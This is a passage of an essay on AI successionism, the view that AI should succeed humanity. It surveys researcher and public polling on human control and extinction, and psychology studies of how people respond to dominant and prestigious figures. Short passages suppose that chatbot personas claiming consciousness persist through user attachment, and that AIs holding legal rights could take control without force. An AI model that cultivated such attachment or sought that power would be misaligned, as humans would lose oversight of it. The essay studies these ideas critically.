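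The questionnaire offered extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so a researcher who thought extinction would be fine could not say so. A reader of the LessWrong post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggested that a few respondents might regard human disempowerment as good, which would explain some puzzling answers. The reader later admitted misreading which questions the post was comparing and noticed that different time limits explained some of the gap between the answers, so the comment is very weak evidence of hidden successionists.

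University College London ran a bigger survey in the summer of 2024, with 4,260 respondents, most of whom had doctorates. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), it asked how they expected AI to affect society, which is a different question from who ought to inherit the future. It also came before reasoning models, so some of the respondents have probably changed their minds about how soon that second question might become practical. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts and sorted them into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent, though someone in either group might welcome or dread a successor.

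One extra question in the next large survey would be enough to distinguish the two ends of Critch's range. With 1,000 respondents chosen at random, the margin of error would be 0.6 percentage points if the true share were 1 per cent, and 1.9 points if it were 10 per cent.

A survey of AI researchers would need careful wording. *Alignment and succession* distinguishes the view that humans should no longer steer the future from the view that a universe without any living creatures could be better than this one, as long as AIs had experiences in it. Many researchers might accept some version of the first view and reject the second. Some people also give joke answers. In a 2013 Public Policy Polling survey, 4 per cent of American voters said that lizard people control society. If 1 per cent of AI researchers are successionists and another 4 per cent say they are as a joke, the survey will show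 5 per cent. It would therefore need a follow-up question, such as whether respondents would still accept replacement if their own children objected.

### Protector or successor?

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) counts arguments about AI's risks across 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately broke down what each guest said about these risks into premises and conclusions, and a third model combined their work. Two people then checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

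The method produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 were about existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues sorted the arguments behind them under several questions, including whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. They found 20 optimistic and 16 pessimistic argument chains on this question. The table gives the three most common arguments on each side. Two arguments tied for third on each side, and the table shows the one more speakers made.

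| Argument | Side | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence will solve threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases | Optimistic | 6 | 5 |
| Machines can carry Earth's life and legacy into space, even if biological humans die | Optimistic | 4 | 4 |
| A future of people, machines or hybrids is not inherently threatening | Optimistic | 3 | 3 |
| AI will make humans obsolete and take their place | Pessimistic | 7 | 6 |
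| The end of all consciousness would destroy everything of value | Pessimistic | 3 | 2 |
| Machines will outlast fragile humans over cosmic time | Pessimistic | 2 | 2 |

The most common optimistic argument is that AI will protect us. The two below it come closer to successionism, and another guest argued, under a different question, that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, because something interesting would still be happening in the universe. At most eight speakers made these last three arguments, out of 364 guest appearances that included arguments about AI's risks. Many of Fridman's guests don't build AI, so this count can't be used to estimate opinion in the laboratories, but it suggests that people seldom defend succession even on a friendly podcast where they have hours to explain themselves.

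Koçak and colleagues also compared pairs of optimists and pessimists to find the premises underlying their disagreements. On existential risk, 40 per cent of these underlying disagreements were about cause and effect, 26 per cent were about forecasts and only 11 per cent were about values. When the AI scientist Yann LeCun tells listeners not to worry, he means that AI will not wipe them out, and he agrees with the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy that extinction would be unacceptable.

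This supports the impression that most optimists about AI are not secretly successionists. But speakers left 42.5 per cent of their value judgements unstated, and the models had to infer them. When an optimist says nothing about extinction, a model will probably infer that he opposes it, as most people do. This method would therefore miss any guests who privately think otherwise.

### A comforting idea for people with an uncomfortable job

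Even if few people hold these views, their appeal to intelligent people needs explaining. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) gives the most detailed account. It begins with engineers who know the argument that humans might be unable to control a much more powerful mind, yet go to work each day to build one. This is uncomfortable because almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. The engineers may also feel sad that AI will outdo them at the things they are proud of, and fear both a catastrophe and ending up on the losing side of history. And they grew up with the well-supported belief that technology makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with the warnings.

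Cognitive dissonance is the strain of holding conflicting beliefs. An idea that relieves this strain is pleasant to believe whether or not it is true. People constantly recombine old ideas and pass on the ones they like, so Kulveit expects them to find ideas that cast AI workers as heroes on the right side of history and promise a good future. Successionism does all of this. If AIs are humanity's worthy children, then building them is noble, their victory is natural and human extinction is not a tragedy.

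Kulveit points out that successionism could draw on ideas that already existed, including Moravec's "mind children", the campaign against speciesism, a low opinion of humans (Faggella has called us "dumb apes") and the belief that history has a direction. Kulveit also includes the old fascist admiration for speed and strength. Andreessen's manifesto paraphrases the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti, who also helped to write the Fascist Manifesto. But humans stay in charge in the passage Andreessen borrows, where technology attacks the forces of the unknown to make them "bow before man".

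Chatbots may help spread the idea. Kulveit argues that a chatbot persona that claims to be conscious and wins its users' affection will tend to spread, because its users keep it going. AI companies discourage such personas because they want their products to seem harmless.

Engineers could relieve the strain more easily by telling themselves that the risk is small, or that it is better for responsible people to build superintelligence first. Kulveit mentions both beliefs and says that successionism is less common. So his theory explains why AI workers want some comforting belief, but not why a few of them choose one that ends in human extinction.

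The theory does predict that the pressure grows as people get closer to superintelligence, both in time and socially. It would count against the theory if successionism were no more common in the leading laboratories than among academics who don't build AI, or if most successionists already held the view before they took jobs building it. The known cases are mixed. The researcher Samuel met fits the theory, but Shiller is a philosopher, and Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when nobody was close to building a superintelligence and people had little to feel guilty about.

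One reader objected that someone could write nearly the same essay about "AI safety", since people who believe they are saving the world from AI also see themselves as heroes. Kulveit replied that he has overlapping concerns about how ideas about AI doom spread. Because the explanation fits both sides, we can't use it to judge which is right.

### An old story about paradise

Another explanation is that these ideas are religion in a new form. Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) describes a dream that technology will fix a broken world, save the body from death and free the mind from matter. It draws on the scholar Robert Geraci, who argued in 2008 that Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil promise a paradise like the one in Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, where the faithful receive new and perfect bodies.

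This fits uploading very well, since believers expect to be saved, but it fits successionism less well. A Christian hopes to be in heaven after death, whereas Shiller's last humans will be dead while others enjoy the paradise. Verdon's talk of faith sounds religious, but that doesn't show that his views came from religion. People everywhere fear death and hope for something better, so they might invent similar stories independently.

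If successionism derives from religious stories about the end of the world, it should be more common among researchers who grew up with those stories. The religious explanation would be doubtful if engineers in Beijing or Tokyo were just as attracted to successionism as engineers in San Francisco, and no more familiar with the stories than other people in their own cities. Nobody seems to have compared these groups.

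### Money and showing off

Money is the more obvious motive. People who own shares in an AI company gain if AI advances quickly and governments leave it alone, which is also what e/acc recommends. Money explains successionism much less well. A company that wants customers, investors and friendly politicians does better to say that AI will cure cancer and make everybody rich, as most AI companies do, than to say that people should give way to AI.

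Status may explain more of why these views spread. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in June 2026, Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers San Francisco's subcultures, describes a fractured industry in which people's motives range from genuine optimism about humanity to technological determinism. She has also used the phrase "vice signalling", which means showing off disregard for ordinary morality to look bold or clear-sighted. Someone at a party who calmly says that humans are finished may impress people who would find a more hopeful view dull.

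If people endorse succession as a form of vice signalling, they should do so more often in front of an audience than in an anonymous survey. The evidence is mixed. On social media, e/acc supporters with joke names compete to sound fearless. But Critch heard his colleagues' views in private conversation, and Lanier passes on complaints about the public that researchers don't make in public. Vice signalling therefore explains the memes better than it explains the engineers who quietly think that humanity should step aside.

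None of these explanations settles whether successionism is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, and he was right about the structure despite the absurd way he arrived at it. Kulveit, who thinks successionism is false and dangerous, explains its spread without debating its truth and puts his counter-arguments in an appendix. One of them is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then act as if they had shown that the form we are likely to get would be good. That objection is equally strong however successionists came to their view.

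The reason people hold a belief affects how much weight their agreement deserves. If a hundred engineers would have come to believe in succession whether or not it was a good idea, because the belief comforted them, then their agreement is no evidence in its favour, though their arguments are still worth reading.

### Friends in high places

E/acc has richer and better-connected supporters than successionism. Andreessen, who listed e/acc thinkers among his patron saints, said in December 2024 that he had been spending about half his time at Trump's Florida club, helping with the new administration. Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen's firm, became a White House adviser on AI. In August 2025 the firm joined Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and others in backing Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light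 regulation. Y Combinator, under Garry Tan, organised start-ups against a California bill on the safety of large AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

These people have wanted much the same things as e/acc and have often got them. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety. But it is hard to show that e/acc influenced this. Technology investors would oppose regulation even if they had never heard of e/acc's ideas, and officials who fear falling behind China also want speed. Good evidence of influence would be a policy that e/acc wanted and the AI industry did not, or an official who credited Verdon's ideas for a decision, but neither has come to light.

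The accelerationists have also lost some fights. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which much of the industry had supported. Two months later California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a narrower safety law for the largest AI developers.

Even the policies that suit e/acc have a different justification. Trump's January 2025 order calls for American dominance in AI "to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". That power is meant to benefit the people of a country run by humans, so a successionist would find little to like in the order apart from faster AI development.

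## What does the public want from a mind more powerful than ours?

The claim that most people want a powerful actor to preserve what they value has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is nearly true by definition, because valuing something usually includes wanting it to last. There are exceptions, such as a smoker who enjoys cigarettes but would be glad to lose the taste for them. Successionists can accept the weak form too, so it is no argument against successionism. Dan Faggella, for example, values consciousness and would be appalled by a successor that let it die out.

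The strong form specifies what people value. They might want humanity to survive, humans to keep making the important decisions, or people's lives to go well whoever decides.

Suppose a woman looks after her disabled son and worries about what will happen to him when she dies. She wants any powerful AI to keep him safe and happy, so she accepts the weak form. She also wants humanity to survive. But if an AI could guarantee her son good care for life, she might gladly let it set taxes and write the laws, because she never much minded who did. She therefore cares about survival and good outcomes, but not about human control. She might change her mind and want a vote, for her son's sake, if the AI closed the day centre where he has friends on the grounds that robots could look after him better at home.

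Many people may value control as insurance against decisions that hurt them. Others think self-government is worth having even when it leads to worse decisions. In an opinion poll, both groups will say they want humans in charge.

### Who should make the decisions?

Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, describes the survey that bears most directly on the strong form. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that often works for Democrats, asked slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to be representative of American adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. In the results that Teslo published on November 28, 2026:

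- 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI
- 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions
- 67 per cent viewed an AI-run future negatively
- 65 per cent opposed a world without work, and 20 per cent welcomed it
- 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI
- 58 per cent would push a button to stop AI from advancing
- 45 per cent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all

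With a sample of this size, the margin of error is about 2 points, so chance can't explain most of these majorities. But the answers are less uniform than they look. At least 9 per cent of respondents wanted humans to make all major decisions but did not reject living in a world run by a superintelligence. Some may have been unsure, and others may have thought they could tolerate a world they would not choose.

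Another poll also found strong support for human control. The Associated Press, in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre the news agency shares with NORC at the University of Chicago. About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation.

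People who gave these answers probably wanted to stay alive as well as to keep control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that he worried most about losing his job, but he also mentioned *Terminator*, a film in which "the robots came back and killed everybody". Anyone who has that film in mind will want human control, whether or not they value self-government.

Control is also not always people's main worry. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people gave priority to protecting workers. Research published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, asked voters whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control worried them more. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* reports that they leaned toward economic disruption.

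### Using AI is not the same as obeying it

A sceptic might say that people's habits are a better guide to what they want than their answers to pollsters, since Americans who say they distrust AI use it more every year. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on a survey of 5,154 adults that a Rutgers team led in July and August 2026. It found that 72 per cent had used a major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in late 2024, and 27 per cent used AI every day.

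Yet fewer than one in ten would let an AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or who gets a medical procedure first. Between 45 and 54 per cent would not use AI in those decisions at all, while 34 per cent would let it assist with hiring and 26 per cent with parole.

People can use AI without wanting it to make their decisions, just as people who take taxis do not want the driver to choose where they go. Some use of AI isn't voluntary, since 31 per cent of employed respondents said their jobs required it. Among daily users, 48 per cent were worried about the technology.

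Habits could still matter in the long run. A manager who approves every AI hiring recommendation without reading the applications makes the final decision in name only, yet could sincerely tell a pollster that humans should decide.

### Does "AI-run" mean "badly run"?

Teslo describes the Blue Rose results as a rejection of "AI gone right". AI companies do present the futures in the survey as hopeful, but respondents may not have pictured them that way. Gallup (2026) found that Americans still rated AI worse than people at every task it had asked about in both 2023 and 2026, though the gap had narrowed on some, such as driving. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) describes an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 adult citizens in May and June 2026, in which three-quarters thought AI incapable of making ethical decisions. To them, a world run by AI must sound like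 one run by somebody with no conscience. They could reject that world and still welcome an AI they believed to be good.

They may also be thinking of the people behind the AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults in late September, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Fifty-two per cent worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. So when people say humans should be in control, they probably don't mean any humans at all. A superintelligence that obeyed one company's chief executive would be under human control, but many of these respondents would object to it.

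A question about medical scans comes closer to separating control from competence. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than humans at reading scans. 81 per cent still wanted an AI and a human to read them together, and 3 per cent wanted the AI alone. Many people evidently want a human involved even when the machine is better. But they may expect two readers to catch more mistakes than one, which was true of humans and chess engines for about ten years. The question also specified only that the AI was accurate, not that it was benevolent.

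To learn whether people want control for its own sake, a pollster could randomly divide 2,000 respondents into three groups. The first group would read about a superintelligence that governs the country. The second would read the same description and also learn that, over twenty years, the AI had kept people healthy, free and safe. The third would read all of this and learn that voters could remove the AI at any time. If most people accepted the AI after reading about the twenty good years, they had mainly been worried about bad government. If most accepted it only when voters could remove it, they wanted control as well. A difference of more than about 5 percentage points between two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance. Some respondents would not believe in the twenty good years, so the pollster should ask afterwards whether they did.

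### Small changes of wording

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls on the speed of AI development, with margins of error between 2.5 and 3.5 points.

| Poll | Date (2026) and sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September 24–27; 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow work on powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% stop (30%) or slow down (47%) |
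| Economist/YouGov | October 2–5; 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28; 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
| Fox News | January 23–26; 1,005 registered voters | Is the *use* of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18; 2,051 adults | What should companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 55% stop (12%) or slow down (43%) |

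Quinnipiac and CBS interviewed people within two weeks of each other, but their totals differ by 22 points. Unlike CBS, Quinnipiac gave respondents a reason to wait and a natural point at which the waiting would end. Many Americans therefore seem to want a pause for safety, and might be content for AI to advance once they believed it was safe.

The table also helps to interpret Blue Rose's button. Only 12 per cent told CBS that companies should stop developing AI, whereas 58 per cent told Blue Rose that they would push a button to stop it. The button gave people who wanted AI to slow down only two choices, stopping it or letting it continue, and most of them may have chosen to stop it. In the CBS poll, "stop" and "slow down" together drew 55 per cent, close to Blue Rose's figure. The button is therefore weak evidence that most Americans want AI to stop for good.

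How many people say they fear extinction also depends on the wording of the question. In September, 73 per cent of respondents told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but a PsyPost headline read *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. Both could be right, because almost half of the 73 per cent were only "somewhat" concerned, and people can be somewhat concerned about a disaster without expecting it.

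### Who pays for the polls?

Some of the organisations that commission polls about AI would like a particular answer. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that Americans' knowledge of AI was "broad, but not deep", which is a reason for caution about all such polls. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, has reported that 63 per cent of voters want regulation to prevent superintelligence, while 16 per cent disagree and 21 per cent are unsure. PC Gamer covered that poll in *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*.

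ITIF, a technology think tank partly funded by technology companies, accused Blue Rose of using "leading questions and false choices" in an earlier poll about AI. Its paper, *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), said the poll was designed to test messages for Democratic candidates. The paper came out in March, before the November results, so it doesn't show whether the questions behind those results were fair.

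News organisations with less at stake have found similar attitudes. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026), 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and only 11 per cent called AI's effect on society positive. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters oppose companies building superintelligence.

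The Institute for Family Studies had publicly warned against stopping the states from making their own AI laws, so it took care to write neutral survey questions. Several respondents then complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. One called its designers "clearly biased pro-AI", according to *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public is hostile to AI even without leading questions, though such questions may exaggerate the hostility.

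A sponsor's summary can also leave out why people gave their answers. Someone who opposes "a world without work" may love their job, or may expect to be poor without it. Blue Rose had earlier asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Ramamurti, in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, concludes from their answers that Americans want the gains shared broadly and equally. Some of the 65 per cent who reject a world without work might therefore accept it if everyone had a good income, though others would still miss having something useful to do.

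### Would it be bad if humans died out?

Pollsters have often asked about speed and control, but a successionist would want to know what people think of human extinction. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports some of the first experiments on this. In a sample of 183 Americans, 78 per cent judged that extinction would be bad.

They then asked how bad extinction would be, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A large majority of participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people as worse, and one that kills everybody as the worst. Those participants then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because humanity can recover from the loss of 80 per cent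 but not from extinction. Only 23 per cent of British participants agreed with him.

Other participants read altered versions of the story:

| Version | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
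| Survivors go on to a utopia | 77% | 67% |

People in the basic version seem to have focused on the deaths, and losing 80 per cent of humanity is already unimaginable. Extinction seems worse by comparison when nobody dies, or when there is a wonderful future to lose. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert concludes that the public's views on extinction may be relatively unstable, partly because most people have not thought much about it.

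The sterility version is closest to Derek Shiller's proposal that humanity should dwindle peacefully while artificial minds take over. No one dies early, but no more children are born. Even so, 83 per cent of the British participants and 92 per cent of the Americans ranked universal sterility as the worst outcome and no catastrophe as the best. So violence isn't the only reason most people object to extinction. However, Shiller wants people to choose artificial children freely, while the participants read about a catastrophe that made everyone sterile and left no one to come after them.

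Coleman, Caviola and colleagues later let people call extinction good in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). In 2024 they asked 251 Americans, "Would it be good or bad if humanity went extinct" within 100 years, so that no human would ever live again? They had asked similar questions of 185 Americans in 2022 and 143 Chinese people in 2023. In each sample, 66 to 70 per cent answered "bad", 21 to 27 per cent "neither" and 7 to 9 per cent "good".

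Only about 42 people across the three samples called extinction good, and they were not necessarily successionists. Coleman and colleagues did not mention artificial successors in the question about extinction, so someone who thought the planet would be better off without people could give the same answer as someone who hoped machines would replace humans.

The people who called extinction bad are also hard to classify. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. A successionist could answer that AIs would preserve human progress and that a gentle replacement need not hurt anyone. The duty to future generations is harder to answer, unless those generations include AIs. On average, participants considered even painless extinction bad.

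No experiment seems to have directly tested what the public thinks of successionism. In the utopia version of Schubert and colleagues' experiment, the wonderful future is a human one, and extinction means that human knowledge and culture "will be lost forever". A researcher could easily add an outcome in which humans gradually die out while conscious AIs preserve that culture and enjoy wonderful lives. If participants ranked this outcome nearly as high as the human utopia, the strong form of the claim would be wrong about survival. If they ranked it close to ordinary extinction, few of them would share Shiller's view.

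### Would it help if the AI were conscious?

Successionists usually say that a successor must be conscious, or at least that consciousness would make it worth having. The public may not find consciousness in an AI reassuring. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) analyses US surveys carried out by the Sentience Institute, a research group, in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 63 per cent of respondents supported banning AI smarter than humans, and 69 per cent supported banning sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings.

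People who want to ban sentient AI may still respect it. In the same surveys, 71 per cent agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect, and some respondents may have favoured a ban because they did not want anyone to create beings that could suffer. But only 38 per cent supported legal rights for them. Such rights could matter a great deal for succession, because an AI that could own property might grow rich, and if it could also vote, its copies might soon outnumber human voters. Humans could then lose control without any use of force and without deciding to give it up.

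In a series of experiments, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) had participants read short descriptions of an AI that was autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient, both or neither. Sentience made participants more inclined to give the AI moral consideration, while autonomy did more to make it seem threatening. That fits the polls, in which people object mostly to AI making decisions. However, participants also tended to assume that a sentient AI was autonomous, more than they assumed that an autonomous AI was sentient. A successionist who tells the public that a future AI will have rich experiences may therefore make people both care about it and fear it more.

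### Who would let an AI govern?

In Blue Rose's survey, 59 per cent reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI, so up to 41 per cent accept it or are unsure. The pollster Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank, asked 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 whether an advanced AI should have the authority to control most public policy decisions. Beliefnet reports that 41 per cent supported this and 49 per cent opposed it. Support was 55 per cent among conservatives. Of the whole sample, 35 per cent would also give an AI authority over the world's largest militaries.

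These figures are hard to reconcile with the Rutgers survey, in which fewer than one American in ten would let an AI decide on a loan by itself. The difference may come partly from the respondents' age and partly from the word "advanced", which could make them imagine something much better than today's chatbots. Careless answers may also have contributed. In 2022 the Pew Research Center found that, in an online panel anyone could join, 12 per cent of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

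Polling on young people's attitudes to AI is mixed, and it does not show that they generally welcome AI rule. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 28 per cent of adults under 45 thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18 per cent of older people. But in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60.

Party doesn't reliably predict people's views on AI either. The Rutgers researchers found that in late 2024 Democrats had more confidence than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest, by 56 per cent to 45. By August 2026 Republicans had more confidence, by 56 per cent to 44. AI changed a great deal in that time, but so did the government, and people may trust AI more when their own party is in power. Even so, 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation, only 5 points fewer than Democrats.

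Attitudes vary more between countries. Earlier surveys generally found people in Asia and in emerging economies more favourable to AI than people in the West, according to *Public Perception of AI* (2024). In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans.

People in some other countries have also been readier than Americans to give AI political power. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to their data. About half of Europeans and 75 per cent of Chinese respondents were in favour, while 60 per cent of Americans were against. The survey took place before ChatGPT, and many respondents may have been judging their politicians more than AI. An AI with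 a few seats could also be outvoted, so it would be much less powerful than a superintelligence in charge of everything.

People who would let an AI govern don't necessarily admire its power. If they think politicians are corrupt and an AI would be fair, they want better government and care less about who provides it. Coleman and colleagues found that nearly the same share of people in China and the United States call human extinction bad, so a greater willingness to let machines govern may have little to do with wanting them to replace us.

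## Do people admire the powerful only when they are kind?

People polled about superintelligence have to imagine it, but everyone has met powerful humans, and psychologists have studied how people react to them. The results don't support the idea that people admire power only when it comes with kindness. People often favour a winner who is merely not a bully, and they sometimes seem to infer kindness from power.

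### Warmth and competence

The stereotype content model comes from Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002), in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*. In this model, people judge other groups mainly by their warmth (whether they mean well) and their competence (whether they can do what they intend). Each combination tends to produce a different emotion:

| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
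| **High warmth** | Pity | Admiration |
| **Low warmth** | Contempt | Envy |

In American samples, people typically pity the elderly and envy the rich. Warmth is close to benevolence and competence is close to power, so the model seems to imply that people admire power only when it is benevolent, though this is partly due to how it defines admiration. In everyday speech, people also admire competence alone, as when somebody says that Italians admire Germans but don't love them. In the model, that attitude counts as envy, which can include a good deal of respect.

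The model also explains where these judgements come from. People tend to assume that high-status groups are competent and that groups they compete with are cold. An AI that ran a hospital might look competent because of its position, and one that took people's jobs might look cold whatever its goals.

### Prestige and dominance

People can get to the top of a group through dominance or prestige. *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, defines dominance as the part of a social hierarchy that comes from aggression, threats and intimidation. Prestige comes from being competent or useful to others. An apprentice defers to a master carpenter to learn from her, and to a violent landlord out of fear.

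Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, tested whether both routes, dominance and prestige, work in the same group. They put 191 Canadian students into 36 groups of strangers. Each student first imagined crash-landing on the Moon and privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, and each member could earn a $5 bonus if the group scored well. Afterwards the students rated one another on statements such as "I am afraid of him/her" (dominance) and "I respect and admire him/her" (prestige).

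To measure real influence, Cheng and colleagues compared each student's private ranking with the group's final one. If a student ranked oxygen first and the group ranked it third, the distance for that item was two. They took a smaller total distance over all 15 items to mean that the student had more influence.

The table shows correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship:

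| | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, as rated by the group | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence on the final ranking | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Likability, as rated by the group | −0.06 | 0.73 |
| Likability, as rated by outside observers who watched on video | −0.18 | 0.38 |

Students who intimidated others had about as much influence as students who earned respect, but only the respected ones were well liked. So people can follow someone without liking them. The group members did not particularly dislike the intimidating students, though outside observers slightly disliked them.

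This was a mild form of dominance. The average dominance score was 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and participants had no power to sack or evict one another. With a correlation of 0.17, each trait accounted for only about 3 per cent of the differences in influence on the final ranking.

In a second study, Cheng and colleagues tracked the eyes of people watching videos of the groups. Viewers looked more at both dominant and prestigious students than at the others. Zhu (2026) found in *From reading to following* that people reading about possible leaders in a non-threatening situation looked longer at dominant traits than at prestigious ones. But attention is poor evidence of admiration, because people also stare at things they don't admire, such as car crashes.

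### Toddlers and bonobos

Studying toddlers helps test whether people learn to admire power from politics or films, because toddlers have had less exposure to either than adults. In 2018, Ashley Thomas and colleagues showed toddlers aged 21 to 31 months two puppets trying to cross a stage in opposite directions and blocking each other's way. When one puppet gave way and let the other pass, 20 of 23 toddlers then reached for the winner, according to the University of California, Irvine. When the winner instead knocked the other puppet out of the way, 18 of 22 toddlers reached for the loser. If toddlers chose at random, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would occur about 4 times in 1,000.

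"Human toddlers prefer winners," Thomas said, "but they seem to avoid bullies." The winner in the first version got its way without using force, but it did nothing kind. So the experiment suggests that cruelty can make power unappealing, but not that power has to be kind to be appealing.

UCI's *Babies prefer those who defer in conflicts, toddlers pick winners* (2019) describes a follow-up in which younger babies preferred the puppet that gave way, and places the shift to preferring winners between 16 and 21 months. Thomas compares the infants to low-status animals that avoid high-status ones for fear of attack. *Toddlers' sensitivity to dominance traits from faces* found that toddlers looked longer at non-dominant faces, possibly because these seemed less threatening. The liking for winners therefore seems to depend on age and situation. Older children don't always avoid bullies. Cheng and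 colleagues cite a study in which three- to six-year-olds rated their more coercive classmates as more likable.

Bonobos are close relatives of humans and unusually tolerant apes, so one might expect them to prefer helpers. Krupenye and Hare (2018), in *Bonobos Prefer Individuals that Hinder Others over Those that Help*, found the opposite in a series of four experiments:

1. They showed 24 bonobos a cartoon of a circle struggling to climb a hill. One shape pushed it up and another pushed it down. The bonobos then chose between paper cut-outs of the two shapes, each on top of a piece of apple, and took the hinderer 62.5 per cent of the time. Eleven of them usually chose the hinderer and two usually chose the helper.
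2. A person dropped a toy, a second person tried to return it and a third snatched it away. The 22 bonobos who watched showed no clear preference overall, but the 14 adults approached the snatcher 61 per cent of the time.
3. With 18 adults, Krupenye and Hare first recorded which of the two people each bonobo already preferred, and then ran the toy scene again. Ten bonobos moved towards the snatcher and three moved away.
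4. In another cartoon, one shape repeatedly pushed a second shape out of a spot that both wanted. The 24 bonobos chose the dominant shape 60 per cent of the time.

Krupenye and Hare suggest that bonobos like hinderers because hinderers look dominant, and a dominant individual makes a useful ally. They add that dominance may explain only part of the preference, because just eight bonobos clearly favoured the dominant shape in the fourth experiment. The adult result in the second experiment is barely statistically significant.

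*Social Behavior*, Hamlin's 2018 commentary on this study, contrasts the bonobos with human infants, who she says prefer helpers. That contrast now looks weaker. *Stability of infants' preference for prosocial others* reports that 13 of 20 infants chose a helpful puppet, which could easily happen by chance. In 2024 ManyBabies, a collaboration of 37 laboratories, published a far larger test using the hill-climbing scene, and about 49 per cent of the infants chose the helper. Other methods have found more support for this preference. In *Friend or Foe*, one adult comforted a person and pushed an object, while another pushed the person and comforted the object. Ten-month-olds more often took a toy from the adult who had comforted the person, and 29-month-olds also favoured that adult.

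The bonobos' choices may not explain Richard Sutton's "whoever wins." Nobody has run such experiments on successionists, and an ape that picks a strong ally expects to benefit from the alliance, while someone who welcomes a successor to humanity may expect to get nothing from it.

### Why some voters want a dominant leader

Adults often vote for leaders whom others find frightening. Kakkar and Sivanathan (2017) argue in *When the appeal of a dominant leader trumps a prestige leader* that this happens because economic trouble makes people feel they have lost control of their lives, and a forceful leader promises to restore it.

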